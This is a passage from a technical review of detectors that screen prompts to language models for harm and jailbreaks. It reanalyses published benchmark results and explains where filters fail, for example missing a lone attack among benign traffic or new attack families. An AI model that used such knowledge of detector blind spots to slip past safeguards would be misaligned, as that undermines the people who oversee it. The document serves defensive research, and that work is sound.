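| Coverage | 1 if the new prompt's ball contains at least one reference prompt, otherwise 0 | yes |

Precision and recall have other meanings in classification, but here all four features describe a single prompt. Low values suggest that the prompt is unlike the safe ones.

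### Results on toxicity and jailbreak benchmarks

The table lists the reported false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate on six collections of toxic or hateful text. The T3 results are for its support vector machine version. DuoGuard and PolyGuard are specialised safety models, and Perspective API is a commercial toxicity scorer.

| Benchmark | T3 | Perspective API | PolyGuard | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
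| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 75.2% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% | 22.2% | 61.7% |
| HatEval | 4.1% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 81.2% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% | 91.1% |
| CivilComments | 17.2% | 14.1% | 54.5% | 67.4% |
| HASOC | 18.6% | 40.6% | 52.1% | 82.3% |

Ganguly and colleagues describe the OffensEval result as a 37-fold reduction over the best baseline, but they compare T3 with DuoGuard, and Perspective API does better than DuoGuard on all six benchmarks. T3's rate is about 26 times lower than Perspective API's on OffensEval, three times lower on Davidson, and slightly higher on CivilComments. T3 still has the best result on the other five benchmarks.

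T3 is much weaker on harmful requests and jailbreaks. The better of its two versions has a reported rate of 15.8% on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, but between 45% and 81% on the other five benchmarks of this kind. Other methods do better on three of them. On HarmBench, for example, Llama Guard 3 1B, a safety classifier from Meta, has a rate of 36.0% when its output is read as a continuous score, against 58.5% for T3.

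The choice of encoder also seems to matter a lot. When Ganguly and colleagues repeat the toxicity tests with a larger embedding model of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the rate on OffensEval rises from 2.0% to about 40%. They say elsewhere that performance stayed strong with different encoders, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

### Which error the tables report

Ganguly and colleagues define harmful prompts as the positive class, but their results suggest that they used safe prompts as the positive class instead. This is easiest to check with OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe prompts that sound dangerous enough for filters to block them by mistake. The test set has 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. If the rates in the table were shares of the safe prompts, they would be multiples of 1/1,500, but all except one are multiples of 1/600, allowing for rounding. For example, T3's 22.17%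 is 133 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives that figure.

The F1 scores are consistent with this. F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives found. Five poor baselines each have a best F1 of 0.8333, which is exactly what a filter gets by calling every prompt safe if safe is the positive class. If harmful were the positive class, calling every prompt harmful would give 0.444. The AdvBench rates are also consistent with this, since they are all multiples of 1/520 and AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts.

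So the tables appear to treat safe prompts as the positive class. If so, their "false-positive rate" is the share of harmful inputs the detector misses when it flags 5% of safe prompts. The toxicity results probably follow the same convention, although it is impossible to be sure from their figures. If they do, T3 catches 98% of the offensive posts in OffensEval while flagging 5% of safe prompts, which is still a very good result.

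The reversal changes the conclusion about over-refusal. On OR-Bench, T3's rate is 22.2% with a Gaussian mixture and 25.2% with a support vector machine, compared with 43.5% for DuoGuard, 53.2% for PolyGuard and 14.8% for Llama Guard 3 1B. Ganguly and colleagues present such figures as a 75% reduction in over-refusals compared with traditional methods. But if the rates are misses rather than false alarms, every method wrongly flags 5% of safe prompts, and the table can't show which one over-refuses least.

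The OR-Bench test also doesn't measure how a benign-side detector handles safe prompts unlike those in its training set, which is the hard part of over-refusal for such a detector. Ganguly and colleagues refitted T3 for this test on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, so the 1,500 in the test set were similar to ones it had been fitted on. Although they fitted T3 to OR-Bench themselves, they suggest that Llama Guard's low rate reflects overfitting to that dataset.

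### Separating harm or separating sources

In nearly all of these tests, the safe and harmful items come from different collections. The safe items are held-out prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, all sets of instructions for assistants, though an appendix also lists a fourth source, hh-rlhf. The items in OffensEval, Davidson and HatEval are social media posts. A detector could therefore score well by telling instructions from social media posts, without responding to harm.

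The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. T3 does best where the harmful text differs in form from the safe text, and worse where both are requests to an assistant. But the attack benchmarks may be harder because harmful requests, unlike most offensive posts, can contain no offensive words.

The tests of generalisation have the same weakness. Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.99 for harmful prompts about code and about human resources, and between 0.977 and 0.982 for toxic prompts in 14 languages, all without retraining. They conclude that harmful content has a consistent geometric signature across domains and languages. But the safe prompts in the code test are the general mixture of instructions, so a detector that rejected every programming question, including harmless ones, would get the same score. The language test raises the same doubt if its safe prompts were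 mostly English, and the description of T3 as trained only on safe English text suggests they were. An operator would need to know how many ordinary German questions the filter flags.

A fairer test would use safe and harmful prompts from one source. WildGuardMix, a collection with labels for harm, could have supplied both. Ganguly and colleagues used it only for harmful prompts, and counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled either "harmful" or "adversarial". Flagging a harmless request written in the style of a jailbreak would therefore count as a success for T3.

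Ganguly and colleagues ran one test within a single source, the hh-rlhf dataset, which contains pairs of responses, one of which human raters preferred. T3 and every other method performed at about chance level when the preferred responses were treated as safe and the others as harmful. This is weak evidence against T3, since the two responses in a pair often differ by only a few words and the preferred ones also contain profanity. Ganguly and colleagues reasonably conclude that the method needs carefully selected safe data and fails when the two classes overlap.

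T3's most encouraging result is on HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful instructions as questions from a curious student, which might be expected to pass as ordinary. T3, fitted to 1,250 prompts from Dolly, reaches an AUROC of 0.98, and the reported rate of 4.35% corresponds to 2 of the 46 attacks. But the attacks share distinctive phrasing, and the test included no real students' questions phrased the same way, so T3 may have detected the phrasing.

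### A score that depends on the other prompts

Recall and coverage depend on the batch, so the same prompt can get different scores in different batches. Suppose embeddings have one dimension, k is 1, and the reference prompts are at 0, 1 and 3. A new prompt at 1.5 falls in the balls around 1 and 3, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/3, whatever else is in the batch.

If the only other prompt in the batch is at 1.7, the new prompt's ball has a radius of 0.2 and contains no reference prompts, so recall and coverage are both 0 and the prompt looks unusual. If the other prompt is at 6 instead, the radius is 4.5 and the ball contains all three reference prompts, so recall and coverage are both 1.

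Ganguly and colleagues prove that a safe prompt in a safe batch of n prompts has an expected recall of k/n. With k = 5, that is 0.005 in a batch of 1,000 and 0.156 in a batch of 32. A fixed threshold therefore keeps the same meaning only if the batch size and the mix of traffic in the batch stay the same.

Their proof also applies to a single attack in otherwise benign traffic. One reference prompt and the n − 1 prompts in the batch other than the attack are all independent draws from the benign distribution, so each of the n is equally likely to be the closest to the attack, the second closest, and so on. The reference prompt lies inside the ball centred on the attack if it is among the k closest, which has probability k/n. The probability is the same for a safe prompt, because the argument does not depend on where the centre is. The same symmetry applies to coverage, so neither feature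 carries any information about an isolated attack.

Recall and coverage become informative when attacks arrive in groups. Similar attacks are each other's nearest neighbours, so the balls around them are small and may contain no safe prompts. A benchmark with thousands of harmful items creates this situation if evaluators score the items together. Recall and coverage could therefore help an operator notice a wave of similar attacks, but benchmark results that rely on them may overstate how well the detector catches a lone attacker.

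T3 relies heavily on the two features other than precision and density. When Ganguly and colleagues removed those two, the reported error rate on four benchmarks rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. The higher range is probably the better guide for a filter that has to judge prompts one at a time with a fixed threshold.

Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, so that it can stop a response partway through. The code waits until enough responses are ready, then checks them as a batch. With batches of 32 and a check about every 20 tokens, T3 slowed generation by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. This test measured only speed, not whether T3 still detects harm in batches of 32.

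### LatentBiopsy: one angle and 200 safe prompts

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) describes a much simpler detector, LatentBiopsy, which is fitted only to benign inputs and avoids the batch problem. It reads the screened language model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so it can block a prompt before the model starts to answer.

To fit it, an operator collects the hidden states f(x) of 200 safe prompts at one layer and computes their leading principal component c, the direction in which they vary most. Each prompt then gets an angle from that direction:

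θ(x) = arccos( f(x)·c / ‖f(x)‖ ).

The safe prompts' angles have a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood of θ under a normal distribution with these values, which apart from a constant equals

(θ(x) − μ₀)² / 2σ₀².

Because of the square, unusually small and unusually large angles both count as anomalies. Llorente-Saguer tested two small families of Qwen models and found that harmful prompts deviate in opposite directions. The table shows the versions trained to follow instructions, with angles converted to degrees. The last column follows from the reported precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) at 90% detection.

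| Model | Mean angle, safe | Mean angle, harmful | AUROC | FPR at 90% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 67° | 103° | 0.950 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 101° | 75° | 0.942 | 13% |

Harmful prompts lie further from the leading safe direction than safe prompts do in Qwen3.5-0.8B, but closer to it in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A detector that flagged only large angles would therefore work on the first model and fail on the second. Similarly, in Ganguly and colleagues' comparison, Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings has an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench because the harmful instructions are closer to the centre of the safe data than most safe prompts are. An input can evidently be unusual without being far from the centre, so Llorente-Saguer's two-sided score is a sensible response.

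Across six versions of the two models, the AUROC ranges from 0.937 to 0.964, but Llorente-Saguer chose the layer using the evaluation data, although the AUROC differs by less than 0.08 between layers. At 90% detection, the filter flags 7% to 13% of safe prompts, which is too many for most services. The normal distribution also fits poorly in the tails. For the two models in the table, it implies that the filter would flag about 3% of safe prompts at that threshold, but the actual share is 10% to 13%.

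The AUROC between harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound aggressive is 1.000 in all six versions. But the harmful prompts come from AdvBench, the harmless ones from XSTest and the safe training prompts from Alpaca, so the harmful and harmless classes again come from different datasets. The angles of the harmful prompts have a standard deviation of only two or three degrees, compared with 10 to 16 for the safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer acknowledges that the simplest explanation is a narrow sentence template shared by the AdvBench prompts, and says the key remaining experiment is a test on more varied attacks.

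LatentBiopsy works about as well on "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the internal direction that produces refusals. Llorente-Saguer takes this as evidence that a model represents harmful intent separately from its tendency to refuse, but the detector could also be picking up AdvBench's sentence template, which the model would still represent after the removal. If harmful intent is represented separately, an outside detector would keep working after someone strips a model of its safeguards.

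### What a rejection means

The argument for modelling only benign inputs is strongest for previously unseen attacks. As Ganguly and colleagues point out, the operator of a classifier trained on known attacks is in a race with attackers. An attacker needs only one pattern that is missing from the training data, so the operator has to keep adding new ones. A detector fitted to benign inputs needs no list of harms or theory of what an attack looks like. Safe examples are also plentiful, and T3 reaches an AUROC of about 0.9 with 1,000 of them.

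The argument relies on the assumption that harmful prompts must deviate from ordinary language. That is plausible for ciphers and strings of nonsense characters, but much less so for a plain request on a sensitive subject. Ganguly and colleagues prove that if a share α of harmful prompts falls outside the support of the benign class, the average precision feature of harmful prompts approaches 1 − α as the reference set grows. With α = 0.3, 70% of harmful prompts would fall inside the safe region, and more safe data would not change this. Density can still help if harmful prompts gather in the sparse parts of the region, but no score fitted only to benign prompts can separate harmful prompts from common legitimate ones that look the same.

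The opposite error, rejecting a legitimate input, is just as important. A rejection means that the input is unlike the benign sample, which is true of both new attacks and new legitimate uses. Suppose a cooking assistant starts to offer wine recommendations. Questions about tannins are unlike anything in the detector's training set, so it may reject them as readily as a request in cipher. FreqMask-KM had this problem when Chen and colleagues tested it on benign inputs from two new datasets. Lowering the detector's sensitivity would let through more questions about wine, but also more attacks that are about as unusual.

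Even with familiar traffic, most of the prompts a detector rejects may be benign. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful and the detector catches 95% of them at a 5% false positive rate, it rejects 95 harmful prompts and 4,995 benign ones, so fewer than 2% of the rejected prompts are harmful. The detector's score cannot sort the rejected prompts further, because it measures only distance from the benign sample.

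Ganguly and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on its training data, and that supervised classifiers also do badly when the domain changes. This is true, but the errors differ. A supervised classifier may accept a question about tannins because nothing in it resembles known harm, whereas a detector fitted only to benign inputs is designed to flag anything unlike its training data.

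The objection matters much less for a narrow service whose operator wants to exclude nearly everything unlike the benign sample anyway. Ganguly and colleagues tested a filter for a mathematics assistant, treating mathematical problems as the safe class and philosophy, literature and cooking as outside it. Nearly all methods did extremely well, including simple ones that failed on toxicity. For a general assistant, they suggest combining T3 with a slower method that reasons about intent in borderline cases.

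## Fitting a detector to the harmful class

When a benign-side detector rejects a prompt, the operator learns only that the prompt is unusual. A harmful-side detector, fitted to known attacks and harmful requests, sometimes accepts such a prompt, which means the prompt resembles something people have already labelled harmful. The operator learns very little if this detector also rejects the prompt, because the harmful examples are incomplete and attackers keep changing what they send.

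### Why acceptance counts for more than rejection

Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful. A harmful-side detector accepts 54 of them, along with 0.1% of the benign prompts, or about 100. Bayes' rule says that each result multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio of its frequencies in the two classes:

odds after = odds before × P(result | harmful) / P(result | benign).

| Result | Share of harmful prompts | Share of benign prompts | Odds multiplied by | Probability of harm afterwards |
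|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 54% | 0.1% | 540 | 35% |
| Rejected | 46% | 99.9% | 0.46 | 0.05% |

The probability that a prompt is harmful starts at 0.1%, so acceptance raises it a lot, while rejection only halves it. Most accepted prompts are still benign in this example. For 90% of them to be harmful, the detector could accept only 6 of the 99,900 benign prompts.

The operator can measure the 0.1% precisely, since benign traffic is plentiful. The 54% depends on which attacks people use. If they all switch to a method that is missing from the training data, the detector may accept none of their prompts as harmful, and a rejection is then no evidence that a prompt is safe. The operator would see only a fall in accepted prompts, which looks the same as a fall in attacks.

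This may be why one-class detectors in computer security usually model the benign class. *Enhanced Consistency Bi-directional GAN (CBiGAN) for Malware Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the standard approach as training only on benign software, since malicious samples can be scarce, noisy and constantly evolving. A detector fitted to the harmful class suits the narrower job of recognising known attacks, including altered copies of them.

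### One region or one per attack family

Harmful prompts may have little in common apart from their label. A single smooth region around hate speech, requests for weapons and ciphered text would also cover the space between them, where benign prompts may lie. Fitting a separate region to each group avoids this and shows the operator which kind of harm a prompt resembles. The best grouping depends on the features. Sentence embeddings mostly represent topic, so they suit grouping by category of harm. Grouping by attack method needs features that capture the form of the prompt, because a jailbreak template can be used with a request on any topic.

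Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) fit one region per attack method in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*. They reduce the language model's hidden states to at most 32 dimensions, then compute a mean and covariance matrix for each known method. They convert a new prompt's squared Mahalanobis distance from each method's mean into a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of that method's calibration prompts that lie at least as far out. If the p-values for all known methods stay low over a run of prompts, none of those methods explains the prompts.

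Their detector averages the evidence against each known attack method over the last 10 prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-matching method fits badly three times in a row. It detected 46% of unseen attack methods. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 65%, but earlier prompts can keep affecting its decisions after the attacker switches methods. With either version added, an existing defence escalated 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. However, the test assumes a stream made up of attacks. In ordinary traffic, nearly all prompts would match no known attack, so the lack of a match could not serve as an alarm.

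Separate regions also add up their false positives. Suppose an operator runs 20 family detectors, each of which accepts 0.1% of benign inputs, and flags an input if any of them accepts it. Then

P(at least one accepts | benign) ≤ 20 × 0.1% = 2%.

This bound holds however the regions overlap. If no benign input falls in two regions, the combined false-positive rate is exactly 2%. If the detectors err independently, it is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 1.98%. If they all accept the same benign inputs, it stays at 0.1%. Out of 100,000 benign prompts, the system could flag from 100 to 2,000.

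To guarantee a total false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the operator could allow each of the 20 detectors 0.005%. That is one benign prompt in 20,000, so setting the thresholds reliably would take far more than 20,000 benign examples. An easier method is to put the 20 scores on a common scale, take the most suspicious score for each benign prompt, and set a single threshold on those scores, which automatically accounts for overlap between the detectors' false alarms. Retiring old detectors may also help, since a detector for an attack that nobody uses any more can cause as many false alarms as one for a common attack.

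### How tightly to fit, and to which examples

A looser boundary around the harmful class catches more variants of a known attack but also flags more benign inputs. The operator can count these false positives on ordinary traffic, so a sensible rule is to make the harmful region as large as the maximum acceptable false-positive rate allows.

A harmful region that is too tight is harder to notice. Held-out examples from the same collection often look like the training examples, so the detector appears to generalise when it has only memorised. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal states, found an extreme case in a published set of attacks whose prompts share the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters added at the end. A detector could do well on held-out prompts from this set by recognising that request. The study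 replaced these prompts with 850 different requests in the same attack format, and also tested the requests without the added string.

Near-duplicates can distort the fit as well. Suppose 960 of 1,000 harmful training prompts are near-copies of one attack and the other 40 are all different. A one-class support vector machine with ν = 0.05 may leave up to 50 training prompts outside its region. It could leave out all 40 varied attacks and stay within that limit, so the operator should remove near-duplicates before fitting.

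Overlap between training and test data has a similar effect on reported results. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a filter for jailbreaks and prompt injections, reports recall of 0.806 on one benchmark. Recall was 0.996 on a category that overlapped with the filter's training data and 0.784 on the 9,000 items outside that category. Some of the difference may be because the category was easier.

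Even a single mislabelled example can cause many false alarms. Suppose "How do I kill a Python process?" is labelled as harmful. Programmers ask this often, so a detector whose harmful region includes it could repeatedly flag benign prompts. The operator can find such labelling errors by running the detector on benign traffic and checking which training examples lie closest to the prompts it flags as harmful.

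### Convex regions around known toxic prompts

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, enclose known harmful prompts in convex shapes. They do this to check two-way classifiers rather than to build a detector, but they also measure how well the shapes fit. Each classifier turns a prompt into a vector x of hidden-state values, and flags it if σ(w·x + b) exceeds a threshold τ, where σ is the logistic function. The check asks whether the classifier would flag every point in the region:

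1. Run 10,000 toxic prompts from ToxiGen through the classifier and record x for each.
2. Rotate the axes to line up with the directions in which these vectors vary most.
3. Find the lowest value lᵢ and highest value uᵢ along each axis. These define a box.
4. Compute the lowest value of w·x + b in the box, which always occurs at a corner: z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b. The weights here are the rotated ones.
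5. If σ(z_min) > τ, the classifier flags every point in the box, and the box gets a certificate.

A small example shows why the rotation matters. Let w = (2, −1), b = 1 and τ = 0.5, and suppose the harmful prompts lie at (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both have w·x + b = 3, so the classifier gives each a score of 0.95. But an unrotated box around them also has a corner at (1, 4), where there are no prompts and the sum is −1. The score there is 0.27, which is below τ, so the box fails. After the rotation, the box shrinks to the line segment between the two prompts, where every point scores 0.95, and the certificate holds.

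Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They could not certify any box for any classifier, whether they used a single box or one for each cluster of prompts. The single box fails because it contains all 10,000 prompts used to build it, and each classifier gives at least one of them a very low score, such as 0.003 for Llama against a threshold of 0.80. They fairly cite these scores as confirmation that the holes are real, but running the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts would have been enough to find them.

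Boxes would be hard to certify even without such prompts. Suppose the vectors have d uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the box extends 3 on either side of the mean in each feature, and w has length 1 with equal weights. The values of w·x also have a standard deviation of 1, but at the worst corner of the box w·x is 3√d below its mean. With 4,096 features, that is 192 standard deviations below the value for a typical harmful prompt.

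The boxes also make poor detectors. Kezins and colleagues built them from 9,900 toxic prompts and tested them on 100 new toxic prompts and 100 benign ones. The GPT-2 box contained 83% of the toxic prompts, with a precision of 56%. It must also have contained about 65 of the benign prompts, under the usual definition of precision. Kezins and colleagues describe precision as the share of benign prompts that the box excludes, which would mean it contained 44, still far too many for a filter.

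The Llama box contained only 23% of the new toxic prompts, and using several boxes raised this to at most 28%. Kezins and colleagues conclude that Llama's representations of harm are spread over a wide area. But the number of dimensions could explain much of the drop. A new prompt falls outside the range of 9,900 similar ones on any given axis with probability 2/9,901. If the axes were independent, it would fall within the range on all 4,096 of Llama's axes only 44% of the time, compared with 86% for the 768 axes of a standard GPT-2. The rotation, which also depends on the training prompts, would lower the figure further.

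Gaussian mixtures avoid the empty corners. With diagonal covariance matrices, the mixture's region contained up to 97% of new toxic prompts for Llama, about what one would expect from a region that leaves out the least typical 5%. Precision was lower than with full covariance matrices. Kezins and colleagues also calculated the share of the fitted mixture that scores above the threshold for each classifier: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

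These percentages are reliable only if the mixtures fit the vectors well. Llama's threshold equals the lowest score among the 100 toxic test prompts, so a new prompt from the same source should score below it about 1% of the time. The mixture implies 20%, so it probably describes Llama's vectors badly. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that diagonal matrices ignore correlations between features.

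A certificate covers only the final layer's behaviour inside a region built from known examples, so it would not show that a classifier detects new harms. A rewritten request may produce a vector outside that region. Kezins and colleagues also point out that categories missing from the construction data, such as privacy violations, get no region and so no certificate.

### Letting one class shape the other's region

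An operator who has benign examples can use them to trim the harmful region. Tax and Duin describe a version of SVDD with labelled negatives. For a harmful-side detector with centre a and radius R, it adds a constraint for each benign example bⱼ:

‖φ(bⱼ) − a‖² ≥ R² − ηⱼ, with ηⱼ ≥ 0,

and a penalty on the sum of the ηⱼ. The sphere now has to contain most harmful examples and exclude most benign ones. It still has a finite radius, so unlike a two-way classifier it rejects inputs far from all the harmful examples.

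The clearest evidence on the effects of mixing classes comes from the opposite case, adding labelled anomalies to a detector of normal data. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compares Deep SVDD, which learns only from normal data, with Deep SAD, a variant that also learns from labelled anomalies. In one experiment, the normal class was 6,000 pictures of tops from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and Deep SAD also received 600 pictures of one other item. The table gives the share of each class detected at a 5% false-positive rate, averaged over 100 runs.

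| Test class | Tops only | With labelled shirts | With labelled sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Pullover | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Trouser | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Sneaker | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Boot | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Training on labelled shirts made the detector much better at recognising pullovers but much worse at recognising boots, which it had detected well without any labels. Training on labelled sneakers did almost no harm. According to Ye and colleagues, shirts look like tops, so separating the two requires a large change in the scores, which affects other classes unpredictably. Sneakers already look different from tops, so separating them requires a smaller change.

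The same thing happened with radio signals. When Ye and colleagues added one type of narrowband attack to the training data, detection of a wideband attack fell from 0.99 to 0.38. The size of the effect depends on the model. With an autoencoder that scores inputs by reconstruction error, training with labelled shirts lowered detection of boots only from 0.98 to 0.90. Using a mixture of shirts and sneakers also prevented most of the drop in detection, except for trousers, which are unlike both.

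If this carries over to text, the riskiest examples to add would be harmful requests that look almost benign. A benign-side detector also handles these requests worst, so an operator who adds them would have to check whether performance drops on other inputs.

In *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identify a related problem in classifiers trained on normal data and known anomalies. Such a classifier compares the density of normal data with the density of known anomalies. If the only sick patients in the training data have high blood pressure, the classifier labels a patient with very low blood pressure as normal, because low values are rarer among the sick patients in that data than among the healthy ones.

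They remedy this by adding artificial anomalies spread evenly over the input space. Suppose h₁ = 0.01 and h₂ = 0.0001 for the patient with low blood pressure. The ratio is 100, so the patient counts as normal. If half the anomalies are artificial, with a density of 1 everywhere, h₂ rises to about 0.5 and the ratio falls to 0.02. Lau and colleagues report better results on five real datasets. The method may be harder to apply to vectors with thousands of dimensions, because evenly spread points would rarely land near the embeddings of real text.

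Later work partly supports Ye and colleagues. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) trained an image classifier on a subset of the possible anomalies, and its AUROC over all of them was 75%, compared with 98% for a method that used no real anomalies. To avoid such bias, *Explicit Boundary Guided Semi-Push-Pull Contrastive Learning for Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2022) draws the boundary from normal data alone and only then pushes known anomalies outside it. However, *AnoOnly* (2023) suggests that even a partial set of anomalies can make the boundary clearer and so improve detection of unseen types. Ye and colleagues' results with sneakers are consistent with that.

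### Tests on families left out of training

Tests of one-class detectors fitted to harmful examples seem to be rare. Burnaev and Smolyakov (2016), in *One-Class SVM with Privileged Information and its Application to Malware Detection*, fitted a separate one-class support vector machine to half of each malware family's files, then tested it on the other half together with files from eight other families. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.57 to 0.97 across families. Adding features from the programs' assembly code during training raised the area from 0.67 to 0.81 for one family, but by much less for most others.

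The test files were all malware, so these results show how well the detector tells one family from another. A harmful-side detector's false-positive rate depends on how many benign programs it would accept as harmful, which this experiment did not measure. Burnaev and Smolyakov caution that the experiment does not fully reflect real security work.

*From “Sure” to “Sorry”* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tests a two-way classifier on attacks missing from its training data, using models that accept both images and text. The researchers trained a support vector machine on benign inputs and one set of attacks, using the activity of neurons that they had linked to successful jailbreaks. FigStep attacks write the harmful request inside an image, JAMLLM attacks alter the image mathematically, and JailBreakV is a benchmark that mixes several methods. The table gives the share of attacks detected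 on two models at a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

| Training attacks | Test attacks | LLaVA | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | FigStep | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FigStep | JailBreakV | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| FigStep | JAMLLM | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| JailBreakV | FigStep | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JailBreakV | JAMLLM | 0.94 | 0.85 |

On LLaVA, the classifier trained on FigStep detects every FigStep attack but misses almost half of the JAMLLM attacks. Training on JailBreakV works much better, which Gan and colleagues attribute to its variety. JailBreakV includes attacks of the FigStep type, so the resulting classifier's perfect score on FigStep doesn't test it on an unseen method. The JAMLLM result is more informative, and suggests that an operator gains more from collecting varied attacks than many examples of one type.

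Some classifiers detect nearly all attacks from families they weren't trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector called AdvGuard on attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its operator. The paper leaves each of four attack families out of training in turn. AdvGuard detected 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false positives. But all four families have the same goal, so attacks from an unseen family may still closely resemble the training data. Each test also had only about 1,000 benign prompts, so the result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.3%.

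Leaving out a family also does not remove clues that come from how researchers collected the data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which evaluates prompt-injection detectors, cites a benchmark study that left out whole datasets instead. That study found that random splits inflated the area under the curve by several points and that many of the features detectors relied on were dataset-specific shortcuts.

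## Combining a benign-side and a harmful-side detector

An operator who runs both detectors gets two answers for every input, and these can combine in four ways.

| Benign-side detector | Harmful-side detector | Outcome | Example for a cooking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | rejects | pass as benign | how to replace butter in a cake |
| rejects | accepts | block as harmful | a well-known jailbreak template |
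| accepts | accepts | abstain: ambiguous | which kitchen cleaners are dangerous to mix |
| rejects | rejects | abstain: novel | a request in cipher, or the first question about wine |

With only a benign-side detector, the jailbreak template and the wine question would get the same rejection. The harmful-side detector separates them, so the operator can block the first and review the second. It also prevents approval of the question about cleaners, which a benign-side detector alone would pass. The rule's error rates depend on the two thresholds, which the operator can calibrate separately on each class.

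### Different fallbacks for ambiguous and novel inputs

Both classes have training examples near an ambiguous input, so the operator can estimate how often such inputs are harmful. Suppose 3% are harmful, and the operator considers a missed harmful input 20 times as bad as a blocked benign one. Passing an ambiguous input then has an expected loss of 0.03 × 20 = 0.60, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.97, so passing is better. If 5% are harmful, the expected losses are 1.00 and 0.95, so blocking is slightly better.

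A good fallback for ambiguous inputs adds information that the features lack, for example by reading the rest of the conversation or asking the user what the answer is for. Sometimes a partial answer makes this unnecessary. The assistant can list which cleaners are dangerous to mix, but not explain how to produce a toxic gas.

The operator has no comparable share for novel inputs, because it has no labelled examples near them. Past novel inputs are a poor guide too, since attackers can choose to send more of them. The fallback first has to identify the input, for instance by decoding a cipher or translating a rare language. Grouping similar inputs makes labelling faster, because a reviewer who sees 200 wine questions together can approve them all at once.

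A system can also answer more cautiously instead of refusing. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) tested two responses to prompts that their filter flags: a plain refusal and a safety prompt, which adds instructions reminding the model to be careful. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B.

| Treatment of flagged prompts | Harmful prompts that succeed | Benign prompts refused |
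|---|---|---|
| No filter | 36.2% | 2.5% |
| Safety prompt | 26.9% | 4.0% |
| Plain refusal | 15.5% | 5.9% |

The safety prompt prevents fewer than half as many successful attacks as a plain refusal, but also adds fewer than half as many refusals of benign prompts. This seems a reasonable compromise for ambiguous inputs. It is harder to justify for novel ones, since a model may not recognise harm in a request that takes a form it has never seen.

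### What subtracting the scores loses

A filter can merge the two detectors into one score. Let d_b be an input's distance from the benign examples and d_h its distance from the harmful ones. The difference d_b − d_h is high for inputs closer to the harmful class, so the filter can flag any input whose difference exceeds a threshold.

The next table compares this with the four-outcome rule. Each detector accepts inputs up to a distance of 3, and the threshold for the difference is 0.

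| d_b | d_h | Difference | Verdict from the difference | Four-outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −8 | benign | pass |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | harmful | block |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | on the boundary | ambiguous |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | on the boundary | novel |
| 9 | 14 | −5 | benign | novel |

The inputs at (1, 1) and (9, 9) get the same score, although one is near both classes and the other is far from both. A filter that abstained whenever the difference was close to zero would catch both, but it could not choose the right fallback for each. It would also pass the input at (9, 14), which is well outside the benign region but even further from the harmful one.

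Likelihood ratios explain the loss more exactly. Suppose each class follows a normal distribution, the two covariance matrices have the same determinant, and the distances are Mahalanobis distances. The log density of each class is then a shared constant minus half the squared distance, so

log [p(x | harmful) / p(x | benign)] = (d_b² − d_h²) / 2.

At both (1, 1) and (9, 9) the ratio of the densities is exactly 1. But the densities themselves are 61% of their peak at (1, 1) and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it at (9, 9). The ratio cancels this difference, as it did in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule. The four-outcome rule keeps it by comparing each density with a level of its own:

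p(x | benign) ≥ λ_b and p(x | harmful) ≥ λ_h.

In this example, a distance threshold of 3 corresponds to a level of about 1% of the peak.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma is still a strong argument for the ratio. If every input comes from one of the two known distributions, no other test catches more harmful inputs at the same false-positive rate, and separate thresholds can only add unnecessary abstentions. Separate thresholds become useful when some inputs come from a third source, such as a new attack or a new legitimate use.

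Subtracting plain distances instead of squared ones causes another problem. Because

d_b² − d_h² = (d_b − d_h)(d_b + d_h),

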